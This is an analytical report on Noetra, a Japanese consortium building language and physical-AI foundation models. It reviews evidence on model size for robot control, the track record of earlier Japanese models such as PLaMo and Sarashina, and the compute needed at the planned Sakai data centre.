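The largest model was far ahead when demonstrations were scarce. With five demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 77% of trials on a simulated set of tabletop tasks, against 39% for a 2-billion-parameter model. When the researchers changed the objects and surroundings in tasks the robot had learned, it succeeded in 45% of trials, against 31% for the best smaller model. On a real robot that had to plug in a phone charger, it succeeded in nine of ten trials, against four for the 2-billion-parameter model. If the two models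 were equally good, a gap that large in favour of the larger one would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

Whether size was the reason is less clear. Between 2 billion and 32 billion parameters, most gains on the harder tests were small or absent. On simulated kitchen tasks with 100 demonstrations each, every model in that range scored 43% to 46%, while the DeepSeek model scored 55%. One family of models got worse at the altered tasks as it grew from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. The DeepSeek model also has a different developer, training data and design, and it received 568 tokens for each observation instead of 212. Any of these differences could explain part of its higher score.

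Training on robot data made up for most of the difference in the charger test. π0.5, which is much smaller but had trained on large amounts of this data, succeeded 8 times out of 10. When the charger or socket was in an unfamiliar position, it succeeded 7 times out of 15, and the DeepSeek version 8 times out of 15.

More demonstrations closed the gap in some tests too. With 50 per task instead of five, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 95.2% on the tabletop set and the DeepSeek version 95.4%. Each demonstration takes a few minutes, so the gearbox plant could record the extra 45 in an afternoon, which would cost less than four data-centre chips. In the kitchen tasks, however, the large model's lead grew from about five points to nine with more demonstrations.

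*GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compared three vision-language models on real robots and found that the larger ones weren't consistently better. Only PaliGemma2, the oldest of the three, ever managed to fold a shirt.

### From text and video to touch

Noetra plans to begin with language, so it matters how much of what a model learns from text and images carries over to physical skill. *ScaleVLA* is good evidence that some of it does, because its DeepSeek model had no robot training. That model presumably recognised objects and instructions better, which left the action head less to learn. But Xiaomi's 26% shows that learning from text and images can help very little on its own. Xiaomi's model started from a capable vision-language model and had the same final robot training as the others, yet it failed every time at putting away shoes.

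Video of people at work transfers to robots better, under certain conditions. In *EgoScale* (2026), robots with dexterous hands improved steadily as their model trained on more first-person video, up to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. But in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), human video helped only after the model had trained on robot data from enough different places, tasks and machines. Human video then nearly doubled performance in some situations that appeared only in that video. *UniWAM* (2026) found a similar threshold. Adding human video made the robot worse when there was little robot data, and began to help at about 1,000 hours.

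Precision may depend most on data from handling real objects. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that a robot can cope well with new objects and still be clumsy, because its accuracy depends on its manipulation data. The charger test partly suggests that model size also matters, though it covers only one task and a handful of successes. When the large model succeeded, it aligned and inserted the plug in 58 seconds, compared with 86 for the small one.

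Noetra's language model alone won't teach a robot to fit a gear into place. Noetra also needs recordings of movement, preferably from many kinds of workplace, since the most consistent finding in *Physical AI* is that the variety of data matters more than the amount. A thousand hours of recordings would be a modest amount for its 44 investors to supply, if they agree to share them.

### Okanohara's plan

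Okanohara presented the development plan at the FRONTia workshop in July. According to GENIAC, Noetra will build a "reasoning foundation model" and a "generative foundation model". The first is the language and reasoning model that comes first in its timetable, and the second presumably produces images, video and other data. Okanohara listed scaling up, combining different kinds of data, and building world models as challenges. Yoshihisa Ijiri added physical reasoning, safety and the ability to carry out tasks as an agent. NEDO calls the last stage a "world foundation model".

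GENIAC's account gives no model sizes or designs, but Okanohara had explained his general views in April, in a lecture at the Ministry of Finance's research institute. He argued that the gains from simply enlarging the first phase of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, were levelling off. He expected more from reinforcement learning and from better training data, which AI filters and writes. According to his slides, better data can achieve the same result with tens of times less computing. The leading laboratories' base models kept improving through 2026, so the levelling-off now looks doubtful, though better data is useful either way.

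His slides also show a small model outscoring a much larger one on a visual task. An 8-billion-parameter model from Preferred Networks scored 85.2, while Alibaba's Qwen3, with 235 billion parameters, scored 81.6. The slide's example is finding a cardboard box with a red tag on the left of an upper shelf. This is the company's own comparison on a task that suits its model, but factories have many tasks like it.

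The first part of the plan uses proven methods, though Noetra may not use them well. Many developers have built language models that reason and models that take in text, images and sound together. Preferred Networks and Xiaomi have shown that distillation and AI-written training data also work.

Reinforcement learning is proven only in some subjects, such as mathematics and programming, where checking answers is quick and easy. The model tries many answers to a problem, a computer checks which are right, and training makes the steps that led to the right ones more likely. When a robot moves a casting from the crate to the machine tool, someone or something has to check whether it arrived undamaged. Each attempt also takes time, and a bad one can break the gripper. Okanohara hopes that skills learned in mathematics and programming will carry over to other problems. At the workshop, he said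 that physical AI in particular would need more advanced training in reasoning.

World models are further from being dependable. DreamZero and ZimaBlue show that world models can guide robots, but both are built for particular machines and tasks. Noetra wants a world model that many companies can build on and that also covers physical properties such as friction. METI plans to collect data on friction and touch through GENIAC, so much of the training data for this part of the model is still missing.

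The least proven work is in AIST's research track. Okanohara's theme there includes models that learn from little data and keep learning as their surroundings change. A robot that did this could adapt to a new supplier's castings without an engineer retraining it. Another team aims to develop a vision-language-action model (VLA) for robots that work alongside people. Neither goal has a tested method.

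None of this settles how big the model should be, but Noetra could find out fairly cheaply. It could train versions with, say, 10, 30 and 100 billion parameters on the same data, use each to train a separate copy of the same small robot model, and count how many castings the robot removes from the crate. If the count stops rising at 30 billion, Noetra can spend the rest of its computing time on video and force readings. If it is still rising at 100 billion, Noetra would have evidence from robots, which it now lacks, for training a trillion-parameter model.

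## What earlier Japanese models show about the builders

Some of Noetra's engineers have already trained models of roughly 10, 30 and 100 billion parameters, but they built them as products rather than to compare sizes. Noetra has no earlier work of its own, so these models are the best evidence of what its staff can do.

### Three teams that used to compete

Preferred Networks is lending engineers from its PLaMo language model team to Noetra. They include Daisuke Tanaka, who leads PLaMo's development. Daisuke Okanohara, the Joint R&D Project Director, also has duties at Preferred Networks and AIST, so Tanaka may well make more of the daily decisions about training.

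SoftBank and NEC have also trained Japanese language models, Sarashina and cotomi respectively. The three companies have been selling to mostly the same customers and haven't built a large model together before. Each has its own training software and rules for cleaning data, so someone has to choose which to use. PLaMo's are the most likely choice because Okanohara is in charge and Tanaka is on loan.

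Preferred Networks also has some experience with machines. It sells control systems for oil refineries and Kachaka, a small robot that finds its own way around a building. Both have to keep working when conditions differ from the training data, though neither involves picking up a casting.

### PLaMo grows and then shrinks

Preferred Networks released its first PLaMo model in 2023, with 13 billion parameters and a licence that permits commercial use, according to labindex's *PFN*, an entry in an anonymous online directory. Its subsidiary Preferred Elements built the next model, PLaMo-100B, with a subsidy from GENIAC. The company trained this 100-billion-parameter model "from scratch", starting from random weights rather than someone else's.

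Preferred Elements trained PLaMo-100B on 2 trillion tokens of text, according to LLM-jp, a project that keeps a list of Japanese models. The text came from Japanese and English web pages and from sources the company didn't disclose. Preferred Elements then extended the model to images and sound.

NEDO's *100B/1Tパラメータからなる大規模マルチモーダル基盤モデルの構築*, a one-page summary of the results, reports that PLaMo-100B beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3 70B, all strong rivals in 2024, on a Japanese test called Jaster. The test covers six areas, including reading comprehension, mathematical reasoning and whether one sentence follows from another. The company ran it with no examples in the question and again with four worked examples, and PLaMo-100B came first both times.

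Most Jaster answers are short, such as a single word or number, so a program can mark them. That makes the test inexpensive to run and consistent, but a model can do well on it and still write a poor maintenance report or lose track of a long conversation. A developer can also train a model on practice questions in the same format. The result shows that Preferred Elements could build a good Japanese model in 2024, but it doesn't show that the company had overtaken OpenAI.

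The company released the weights from the first phase of training for non-commercial research only. In November 2024 it launched a commercial model, PLaMo Prime, according to Preferred Networks' *Milestones and Awards*. Customers can now rent PLaMo over the internet or run it on their own computers, according to Preferred Networks' *Generative AI foundation models*. They can also get it through an Amazon marketplace, although relying on a US company is slightly at odds with the aim of technological independence.

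Preferred Networks then made its models smaller. For GENIAC's second round, it planned to have AI write much of the training data and then train a mixture-of-experts model with up to 30 billion parameters from scratch, according to NEDO's *ポスト5G情報通信システムの開発*. It wanted this model to beat PLaMo-100B on three Japanese tests. GENIAC's *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2025) lists the company's targets as of April 2025 as 8 billion parameters and less than a tenth of the running cost. Most of that saving comes from the smaller size, since a model with 8 billion parameters needs 12.5 times less arithmetic per token than one with 100 billion.

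It seems to have worked, which is the most encouraging part of the record for a robot maker. Labindex reports that the 8-billion-parameter PLaMo 2.1 matches PLaMo-100B with a seventh of the computing, consistent with the company's own account of its distilled model.

### The one-trillion-parameter test

In the same project as PLaMo-100B, Preferred Elements also tested training a one-trillion-parameter language model, but it didn't finish a usable model of that size. NEDO calls the work on the 100-billion-parameter model "development" and the work on the larger one "verification" of the first phase of training. It gives no score for the larger model and lists only know-how, not weights, for release. People will probably still cite the test as evidence that Noetra's team can work at the size in the headlines.

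The test was still worth doing, because a model of that size is hard even to start. In a common training set-up, the computer stores about 16 bytes for every parameter: two for the weight, two for the direction in which to shift it, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages. For a trillion parameters that comes to:

1,000,000,000,000 × 16 bytes = 16 terabytes

A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory holds one two-hundredth of this, so the engineers need at least 200 chips just to store it, with no room left for intermediate results. They have to split the model across the chips and keep the chips exchanging results without long waits. A short test can show whether the pieces fit, how fast the system runs and whether the prediction error starts to fall, but not whether training will stay stable for weeks or whether the finished model will be any good.

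How far the company was from a full run depends on the design. A standard estimate of the arithmetic in training is six operations for each parameter in use and each token. For PLaMo-100B this gives:

6 × 100 billion × 2 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

Training a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for each token, with the same 20 tokens of text per parameter, would take 100 times as many operations as training PLaMo-100B. But Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters and uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, two and a half times as many as for PLaMo-100B.

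So Preferred Elements had already done about 40% as much computation as went into training a sparse trillion-parameter model. To train one itself, it would also have had to collect nearly eight times as much text and keep hundreds of experts in effective use over a long run, which it hadn't done. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the rest learn almost nothing and the developer has paid for parameters that don't help. NEDO doesn't state whether the trillion-parameter test used a mixture of experts.

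### Sarashina and cotomi

SoftBank's largest model is less of a step toward a trillion-parameter model than its size suggests. SB Intuitions, which Tamba used to run, first trained the 70-billion-parameter Sarashina2-70B on about 2.1 trillion tokens. In November 2024 it released a version with roughly 460 billion parameters, which it had made from the smaller model by *sparse upcycling*.

Each layer of a language model has a part that relates tokens to each other and a larger part, the feed-forward block, that processes each token separately. In sparse upcycling, the engineers make several copies of every feed-forward block (eight, in this case), add a router to choose among them, and continue training so that the copies drift apart and specialise. They don't copy the rest, which is why eight times 70 billion doesn't come to 560 billion. If about 56 billion of the original parameters are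 in feed-forward blocks, the new total is:

14 billion + 8 × 56 billion = 462 billion

This is a sensible way to save money, since the copies start with everything the original has learned. But SB Intuitions trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch and then enlarged it, which is easier than training a 460-billion-parameter model from scratch. The large version also came with a non-commercial licence.

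SoftBank chose a 70-billion-parameter model, Sarashina mini, to sell to businesses, possibly because larger models cost more to run. At two bytes per parameter, a 460-billion-parameter model takes up 920 gigabytes and needs at least twelve 80-gigabyte chips, while a 70-billion-parameter model fits on two. Tamba's team, much like Okanohara's, built a very large model for research and then a much smaller one for customers.

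NEC's record is the hardest of the three to check because the company hasn't released its models' weights for anyone to test. It announced a 13-billion-parameter Japanese model in July 2023 and later named it cotomi. In April 2024 it added two versions, Pro and Light, designed to answer quickly on a small number of chips. NEC said that cotomi Pro came close to GPT-4 in quality and answered in about an eighth of the time. It sells cotomi mainly to companies and public bodies, many of which want to keep their documents on their own servers.

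In the joint statement that Honda published, NEC's president calls NEC one of the few companies in Japan that can do everything from training a model to running it for a customer. That seems fair. NEC's engineers may be more useful for getting Noetra's model to work in other companies' factories than for making it large.

### AIST's exploratory track

AIST's researchers, by contrast, have mostly worked on how to train a model when data and chips are scarce. According to 蕃新聞, they are to work with 13 universities and research institutes, including the Institute of Science Tokyo, Cambridge and Oxford, on the exploratory track's five research areas.

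At least one of these partnerships existed before Noetra. In fiscal 2024, a team under Hirokatsu Kataoka of AIST worked with researchers in Germany and Britain, including some at Oxford, on training models with limited data. In its summary of that work, AIST complains that a few big technology companies dominate the field because they can afford the most computing and data.

One of the team's answers is *formula-driven supervised learning*. A program draws the initial training pictures from mathematical formulas, such as those for fractals, which repeat the same shape at smaller and smaller scales. It draws many variants from each formula and labels each picture with its formula. By learning to name the formula from the picture, the model also learns to detect edges, curves and textures. The engineers then continue training it on a modest number of real photographs. Nobody has to label the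 generated pictures by hand or ask a photographer for permission to use them.

The team reports that moiré patterns, the ripples that appear when two fine grids overlap, helped models recognise noisy images better than earlier methods did. An oily lens on a factory camera can cause such noise. The team also used fractals in the early training of an image generator, but says only that the result shows potential.

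Kataoka's image team has also worked on first-person video. Its March 2026 seminar slides list methods for recognising how hands hold objects and for following the steps of a job from the worker's viewpoint. Noetra could use that experience if it trains on recordings of people at work.

Another AIST group built open software for comparing robots, control methods and tasks in imitation learning, where a robot learns from recorded demonstrations. The software can include touch sensors. The group also published recordings for others to train on and a method that turns a single remote-controlled demonstration into many training examples, according to AIST's summary for fiscal 2025. With this method, an operator at the gearbox plant could guide the arm to a casting once and let a program generate other paths to it.

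In fiscal 2023, before the term "physical AI" was widely used, AIST planned its own project on foundation models for the physical world. The project covers images, sound and three-dimensional scans. According to AIST's project overview, it runs from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026, so it ends in March 2027, when Noetra's work on these kinds of data should be increasing.

This is real expertise, but at a small scale. A technique that saves data in a model with a hundred million parameters often stops helping when the developer has a thousand times as much data, and nobody can tell in advance which techniques will still help. Noetra and AIST will have to test the promising ones on larger models, and Okanohara and Yoshihisa Ijiri, who work on both tracks, are the obvious people to choose which ones to test.

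### GENIAC's many small bets

Japan has other model builders besides these teams, largely because of GENIAC. NEDO lists 29 subsidised model projects from the programme's early rounds, for uses including anime, drug discovery, self-driving cars and customer support. GENIAC describes its support as computing subsidies, help with data, and shared knowledge. Takuya Watanabe of METI said at a GENIAC event that Japan shouldn't remain merely a "user" of generative AI.

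The University of Tokyo's project was as much about training people as building models. Between April and August 2024, about 200 graduates of a course on language models formed seven teams, and each built a model with about 10 billion parameters. The best team then built a larger mixture-of-experts model. According to NEDO's summary of the project, this model scored 76 points on a Japanese language test, beating GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had by then replaced with a better model. The Matsuo Institute, which has close ties to the laboratory that organised the teams, is one of Noetra's investors.

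The National Institute of Informatics (NII) used its subsidy to build an open model on the scale of GPT-3. It planned 175 billion parameters and promised to publish its code, discussions and failures. The model it released in December 2024 had 172 billion parameters. Since then LLM-jp, the project NII coordinates, has concentrated on smaller models. *国産LLM「LLM-jp-4.1」公開 商用可のApache 2.0で8B・32B・33Bの3モデル ツール呼び出しに対応* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that NII released three on 28 September, with 8.6, 32 and 33.2 billion parameters. Companies may use and modify them freely. They are the project's first models that can call outside tools, such as a search engine or a parts database, and their fine-tuning used about three times as much text as the previous series did.

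Fugaku-LLM shows its builders' expertise in a different skill, splitting one calculation across many computers. Researchers from several universities, the state institute RIKEN, Fujitsu and other companies trained this 13-billion-parameter model on the supercomputer Fugaku. Because Fugaku has no GPUs, they had to adapt the training software to ordinary processors and spread the work over nearly 14,000 of its computers. They released the model in May 2024, when it was already too small to compete with the best foreign models.

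NTT, which isn't among Noetra's named investors, also trains its own models. In October 2025 it released tsuzumi 2, a 30-billion-parameter model designed to run on a single GPU.

The amount of text these developers trained on is more revealing than the size of their models. DeepMind found in 2022 that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. Developers who expect many customers use far more, because a small model trained on more text is cheaper to run than a large one trained on less.

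| Model | Year | Parameters | Training text, in tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku-LLM | 2024 | 13 billion | 0.38 trillion | 29 |
| Stockmark-100b | 2024 | 100 billion | 0.91 trillion | 9 |
| PLaMo-100B | 2024 | 100 billion | 2.0 trillion | 20 |
| Sarashina2-70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 2.1 trillion | 30 |
| Stockmark-2-100B (beta) | 2025 | 100 billion | 1.5 trillion | 15 |
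| PLaMo 2, largest version | 2025 | 31 billion | 6 trillion | about 190 |
| LLM-jp-4, smaller version | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 12 trillion | about 1,400 |

LLM-jp gives the figures for PLaMo-100B and for the models from Stockmark, a Tokyo company that makes AI for business documents. The figures for PLaMo 2 come from labindex and are less certain. If they are right, Preferred Networks used almost as much computation to train a 31-billion-parameter model as it had for PLaMo-100B, but trained it on three times as much text. The company had evidently decided that its first big model was too large for the data it had.

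These developers learned from their early models, which is a good sign. But no model in the table combines at least 100 billion parameters with more than 10 trillion training tokens, so Noetra would be working at that scale for the first time. The best free foreign models have been trained at that scale for some time. DeepSeek, for example, trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024.

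### Japanese names on foreign weights

Other models that count as Japanese started from foreign ones, and it isn't always obvious which. For its GENIAC project, Fujitsu planned to choose an existing model of between 7 and 46.7 billion parameters and train it further. The upper figure is the exact size of the French company Mistral's Mixtral model. Another project on NEDO's list, a model for the tourism industry, has 405 billion parameters, the same as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, so it was very likely built on Llama.

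Sakana AI's model Namazu adapts weights from Meta and DeepSeek to Japanese language and business, according to Faisal, and its chief executive says training from scratch is the one thing the company still lacks. According to NEDO's 2025 project list, ABEJA, another Tokyo developer, used a later GENIAC grant to further train a language model of at most a few tens of billions of parameters in planning and tool use.

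Reports that Rakuten's largest model derives from a Chinese one are probably right. Rakuten AI 3.0 has about 700 billion parameters, close to the 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3, and Rakuten credited the open-source community when it announced the model in December 2025. Rakuten had also built its first 7-billion-parameter model on Mistral's weights. Training a model seven times the size of PLaMo-100B from scratch would have required an enormous amount of text and computing, and Rakuten would surely have publicized that more.

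Similar size doesn't prove that one model was built from another, because a developer can copy a published design and still train it from random numbers. Anyone with both files can find out by comparing the weights. The weights of two models trained from different random numbers hardly correlate, even if the designs are identical. If one model is a further-trained copy of the other, most of its weights will have changed only slightly, so the two sets will clearly match.

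Rakuten, Fujitsu and Sakana AI all own stakes in Noetra, and engineers from such companies may be excellent at adapting a finished model. But Noetra depends mainly on people from Preferred Networks, SB Intuitions and NEC to design and train a new one.

### Scores against models that no longer matter

PLaMo-100B's win on Jaster and the University of Tokyo's 76 points are both from 2024. They show how these developers' models compared with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are now outdated. A manufacturer choosing a model this winter would compare PLaMo with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or a free model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a win over GPT-4o doesn't show how PLaMo would do against those.

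Okanohara's comparison with Qwen3 is newer, from April 2026, but it covers only one visual task, and Alibaba has since released Qwen3.8. The comparison doesn't show that a Japanese model can match the current leaders in general ability, even in Japanese.

Good Japanese used to be the main selling point of domestic models. In 2023 a company could reasonably choose a weaker domestic model because it made fewer mistakes with honorifics or official documents. That advantage shrinks as foreign models are trained on more Japanese text, and it never mattered much for controlling robots. The gearbox plant needs a model that can understand the foreman's note about cracked housings, but that doesn't require advanced Japanese.

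A useful test would give Noetra's first model and the best free models of the same month the same unpublished Japanese questions, along with photographs and videos from Japanese factories. It should also include multi-step tasks, where a small early mistake spoils the result. If Noetra publishes only a Jaster score and a comparison with a model from 2025, buyers should assume its model did worse against newer ones.

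### A much larger bet than GENIAC

FRONTia gives these people far more money than they have had before. METI's first-year budget for FRONTia is more than 19 times the roughly ¥20 billion that GENIAC's 2026 scheme for cars, drones and ships had for all its winners, and it goes to one joint project. GENIAC has moved towards work that Noetra could use. In May 2026, METI and NEDO chose nine projects on industrial data and two on robot models, according to *METI and NEDO select 11 GENIAC R&D themes backing AI use*.

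More money removes one reason for the earlier models' short training. Preferred Elements might have trained PLaMo-100B on 10 trillion tokens if it could have paid for the computing. But finding enough good text was also difficult, and money solves that less directly. A project that grows this quickly is also harder to manage. Okanohara's team has a record of using limited computing well, but using a very large amount quickly takes somewhat different skills.

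GENIAC could also withstand some failures. When one developer chose a poor design, the others carried on, and NEDO asked them to share what they had learned. If Noetra chooses a poor design for its first large model, the whole programme loses months. Small trial runs would reduce that risk.

The difference in ownership may affect the engineers' employers more than the engineers themselves. Preferred Networks won GENIAC subsidies in all of the first three rounds and kept control of PLaMo. It released PLaMo-100B's weights for research and sold commercial access itself. Under FRONTia, it lends some of its best people to build a shared model that could compete with PLaMo.

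Preferred Networks presumably expects to gain anyway. Its engineers can use far more computing power than the company could buy, and it could later build PLaMo on Noetra's model and skip the most expensive part of the work. SoftBank and NEC can reason the same way. But each of them also has a reason to keep its best data-cleaning methods, or a few of its best people, in-house.

### How much confidence the record supports

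Noetra will very probably be able to produce a decent language model by the end of March 2027. Its engineers have done this several times, and they could save months by starting from the weights of PLaMo or Sarashina instead of training from scratch. The result would still be a Japanese model, though NEDO and the owner of the original weights would have to agree on who controls it.

Noetra's model is much less certain to be as good as the free models that Japanese companies commonly use. The best evidence that it will be is PLaMo-100B's 2024 result and how quickly Preferred Networks then got similar quality from a model a twelfth of the size. But the foreign developers have trained larger models on several times as much text, and have since had two more years of practice. The team has a good chance if METI compares its model with a free one of about 30 billion parameters, but would have very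 little chance against Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The record is more encouraging for the later stages than a ranking of chatbots would suggest, because AIST and Preferred Networks have worked on vision, robots and small models for years. But that work was in separate projects, each covering a limited range of machines and tasks. None of the three language-model teams has built a world model that other companies' robots depend on, so confidence in that part of the plan has to rest on the people and the budget.

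As of early December 2026, Noetra doesn't appear to have released a model or a technical report. The most useful thing it could publish with its first model is an account of what the engineers started from, how many tokens they used, which parts of the training failed, and how the model compares with the free alternatives on the day of release. Once researchers in Japan have the weights, they will be able to check what the engineers started from.

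## Whether the computing power is enough

Noetra's own computing centre is due to open in June 2028 and will give it far more computing power than its engineers had for PLaMo and Sarashina. Until then, Noetra has to rent chips, which are probably enough to train a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The new centre could train a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token. But American companies are building much larger centres, and developers use most of their chips for things other than the final training run.

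### 382 racks

Nvidia (2026) announced the centre on 16 July, the day of Noetra's launch. It is to have about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs and 13,750 Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that prepare data and keep the GPUs busy. The chips come in NVL72 racks, each with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* puts the total at 382 racks, which would hold 27,504 GPUs, so Nvidia evidently rounded the number.

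GPUs in the same rack exchange results many times faster than GPUs in different racks. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, or almost 21 terabytes per rack, so one rack could hold the 16 terabytes needed to train a trillion-parameter model. The other 381 racks make training faster. In the simplest arrangement, each rack trains its own copy of the model on different text, and the racks combine their corrections after each step.

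Noetra plans to start construction in April 2027 and open the centre 14 months later, according to the joint statement that Honda published. Noetra may not switch on all the racks at once. Tom's Hardware sees a hint of a phased opening in Nvidia's statement that the centre would support training trillion-parameter models "as the AI factory expands".

### A former television factory in Sakai

The centre will very probably go into a former Sharp television panel factory in Sakai, near Osaka. 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」* (2026) and Hamamoto give Sakai as the expected location, but neither Nvidia's announcement nor the English joint statement names a site.

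In May, SoftBank (2026) described an AI centre that it was planning at Sakai, with 140 megawatts of power and a computing speed of 110 exaFLOPS. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second, or 1,000 petaFLOPS. Divided among 27,500 chips, 110 exaFLOPS comes to 4 petaFLOPS each, the speed that Nvidia's specification gives for a Rubin GPU in 16-bit arithmetic. Noetra's centre also has 140 megawatts of power, so the two are almost certainly the same machine.

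SoftBank published those figures about seven weeks before NEDO picked Noetra. Either SoftBank was already planning the centre for Noetra, or Noetra took over a plan that SoftBank had made for itself. The site was originally meant to run AI agents developed with OpenAI, according to Reuters' 2025 article *SoftBank, OpenAI to build AI data centre in Japan, Nikkei reports*. It may have room for both those agents and Noetra's work, since DatacenterDynamics reported that SoftBank could expand the site to 400 megawatts.

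SoftBank agreed to buy the land and buildings from Sharp for $676 million, but it is less clear who will own the chips. If Noetra buys them under its contract, they will belong to NEDO. 台灣產經新聞網 reports that the government will buy them with public money. But SoftBank's president promised in July to provide "AI infrastructure", which could mean that SoftBank will buy the chips and rent them to Noetra. The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* notes that Nvidia describes the facility as one Noetra is establishing, rather than as a government purchase, and that this affects who carries the risk.

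Under either arrangement, SoftBank would probably collect rent from a company it co-founded, and the state would pay that rent. NEDO and the other 43 investors therefore have good reason to check what SoftBank charges. Foxconn, the Taiwanese server maker that controls Sharp, may also get some of the work. *SoftBank leads Japan's sovereign AI push, with Foxconn eyeing the compute backbone* (Tu, 2026) describes it as a likely infrastructure partner.

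Noetra has not named a power supplier. Kansai Electric's grid subsidiary runs the power lines in Osaka, but large customers can choose who sells them electricity. JERA, Japan's largest power generator and a Noetra investor, would be an obvious candidate.

The grid connection matters more than the supplier. Osaka prefecture found almost no spare capacity in the grid along the bay and expects reinforcement to take about eight years, according to Re-urbanization's *大阪のデータセンター建設費は世界62市場で2位*. A large centre on an empty plot there would be very unlikely to open in 2028. But the Sharp complex already has high-capacity power lines. The telecoms operator KDDI opened a 48-megawatt AI centre elsewhere in the complex in January 2026, less than ten months after buying its share of the site. Caillavet (2026) reports that KDDI reused the factory's power and cooling equipment. SoftBank can presumably do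 the same, though it hasn't published how much of the 140 megawatts the existing connection can carry.

### Rented chips until 2028

The joint statement doesn't name the Japanese providers whose computers Noetra will use at first, or give the number of chips. SoftBank is the most likely provider. By July 2025 it had more than 10,000 GPUs with a combined speed of 13.7 exaFLOPS (SoftBank, 2025). More than 4,000 of them were Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin, and formed a single machine. In December 2025 SoftBank also started a platform with newer Blackwell racks, which it intended for paying customers and its own Sarashina models (SoftBank, 2025).

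Other Japanese companies could supply some of the chips. In 2024 Nvidia reported that the cloud company Sakura internet planned to expand from 2,000 to nearly 4,000 GPUs of the still older Hopper generation, and later to provide about 10,800 GPUs. KDDI, whose research arm has a stake in Noetra, has its new centre at Sakai. AIST's own supercomputer, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 Hopper chips and would suit its research track.

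All these machines have other users, so Noetra can't count on their full capacity. It also can't simply combine them for one training run. When chips differ in speed, the fast ones sit idle until the slow ones finish, and chips in different cities take too long to exchange results. A reasonable guess is that Noetra's largest runs before 2028 will use something like SoftBank's 4,000 Blackwell chips.

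Noetra could get more computing power sooner. SoftBank plans to open a 50-megawatt data centre in Tomakomai, Hokkaido, in fiscal 2026. At the same power per chip as Noetra's planned centre, it could run about 9,800 Rubin GPUs, which together would be more than four times as fast as the 4,000 Blackwell chips. SoftBank has not promised Noetra any of that space.

### How long a trillion parameters takes

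Of the six operations that training takes per parameter and token, the computer needs two, a multiplication and an addition, to make the prediction, and about four to work out how to shift the parameter. A *dense* model uses all its parameters for every token. For a dense model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text, the sum is:

6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

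For a mixture of experts with 50 billion parameters in use and 30 trillion tokens, it is:

6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

The dense model takes 13 times as much work, even though it reads less text.

Chips never reach their listed speed in training, because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for each other. DeepSeek's V3 model is a realistic example. Training it with 37 billion parameters in use and 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the company reported using 2.66 million chip-hours. Each chip therefore averaged about 343 trillion operations a second, or 35% of its listed speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

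The table assumes the same 35% for Noetra, except in the last row. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which its chips could process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so it reached only about 17% of their maximum 8-bit speed. A Rubin GPU's maximum 8-bit speed is 17.5 petaFLOPS, more than four times its 16-bit speed. The last row assumes that Noetra also reaches 17% of the 8-bit maximum.

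| Computer | Listed speed, exaFLOPS | Dense model, 1 trillion parameters | Mixture of experts, 50 billion in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 Blackwell chips | 9 | 441 days | 33 days |
| All of SoftBank's chips in July 2025 | 13.7 | 290 days | 22 days |
| New centre, 16-bit | 110 | 36 days | 2.7 days |
| New centre, 8-bit | 481 | 17 days | 1.3 days |

The dense model is impractical until the new centre opens, because training it would occupy 4,000 chips for 15 months and the model would be outdated before it was finished. The mixture-of-experts model is feasible now, and most developers of very large models choose that design.

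METI wants a first release by the end of March 2027. To train a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model by then, Noetra would have to start the final run by about late February, or earlier to leave time for fine-tuning and tests. With 4,000 Blackwell chips, it could train a smaller, dense model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in only about ten days. If Noetra really has access to that many chips, a shortage of them is unlikely to be the main reason for a poor first model.

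The real times will be longer because chips and cables fail, and the engineers then have to restart from the last saved copy. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, 27,500 chips would have about one every two hours. Noetra's engineers have never run anything that large, so the first long run at the new centre may well do worse than 35%.

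### What else the chips have to do

A model's final training run usually uses a small part of its developer's computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including around $5 billion on research and development, and that final training runs made up a minority of that $5 billion. DeepSeek said its published cost for V3, about $5.6 million, left out the earlier research and experiments.

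The team needs to run experiments before it trains the final model. To decide how large that model should be, it could compare models with 10, 30 and 100 billion parameters. Training all three on 2 trillion tokens each would take the 4,000 Blackwell chips about six days. That is not long for one question, but a team designing a new model has dozens of them, and it has to repeat some tests at a larger scale because results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

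Reinforcement learning adds a lot more computation. Suppose Noetra gives its model a million tasks and 64 attempts at each, and each attempt takes 100,000 tokens. That makes 6.4 trillion tokens. Generating them takes two operations per parameter per token and training on them takes six, for a total of 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is still only 28% of the original training run.

But chips are much slower at generating text than at training, because they have to fetch the model's weights from memory for each new token. If they reach only 5% of their listed speed while generating, reinforcement learning would take 71% as long as the original run. Reinforcement learning on robot tasks could take even longer, because the computer also has to simulate the crate, the castings and the arm.

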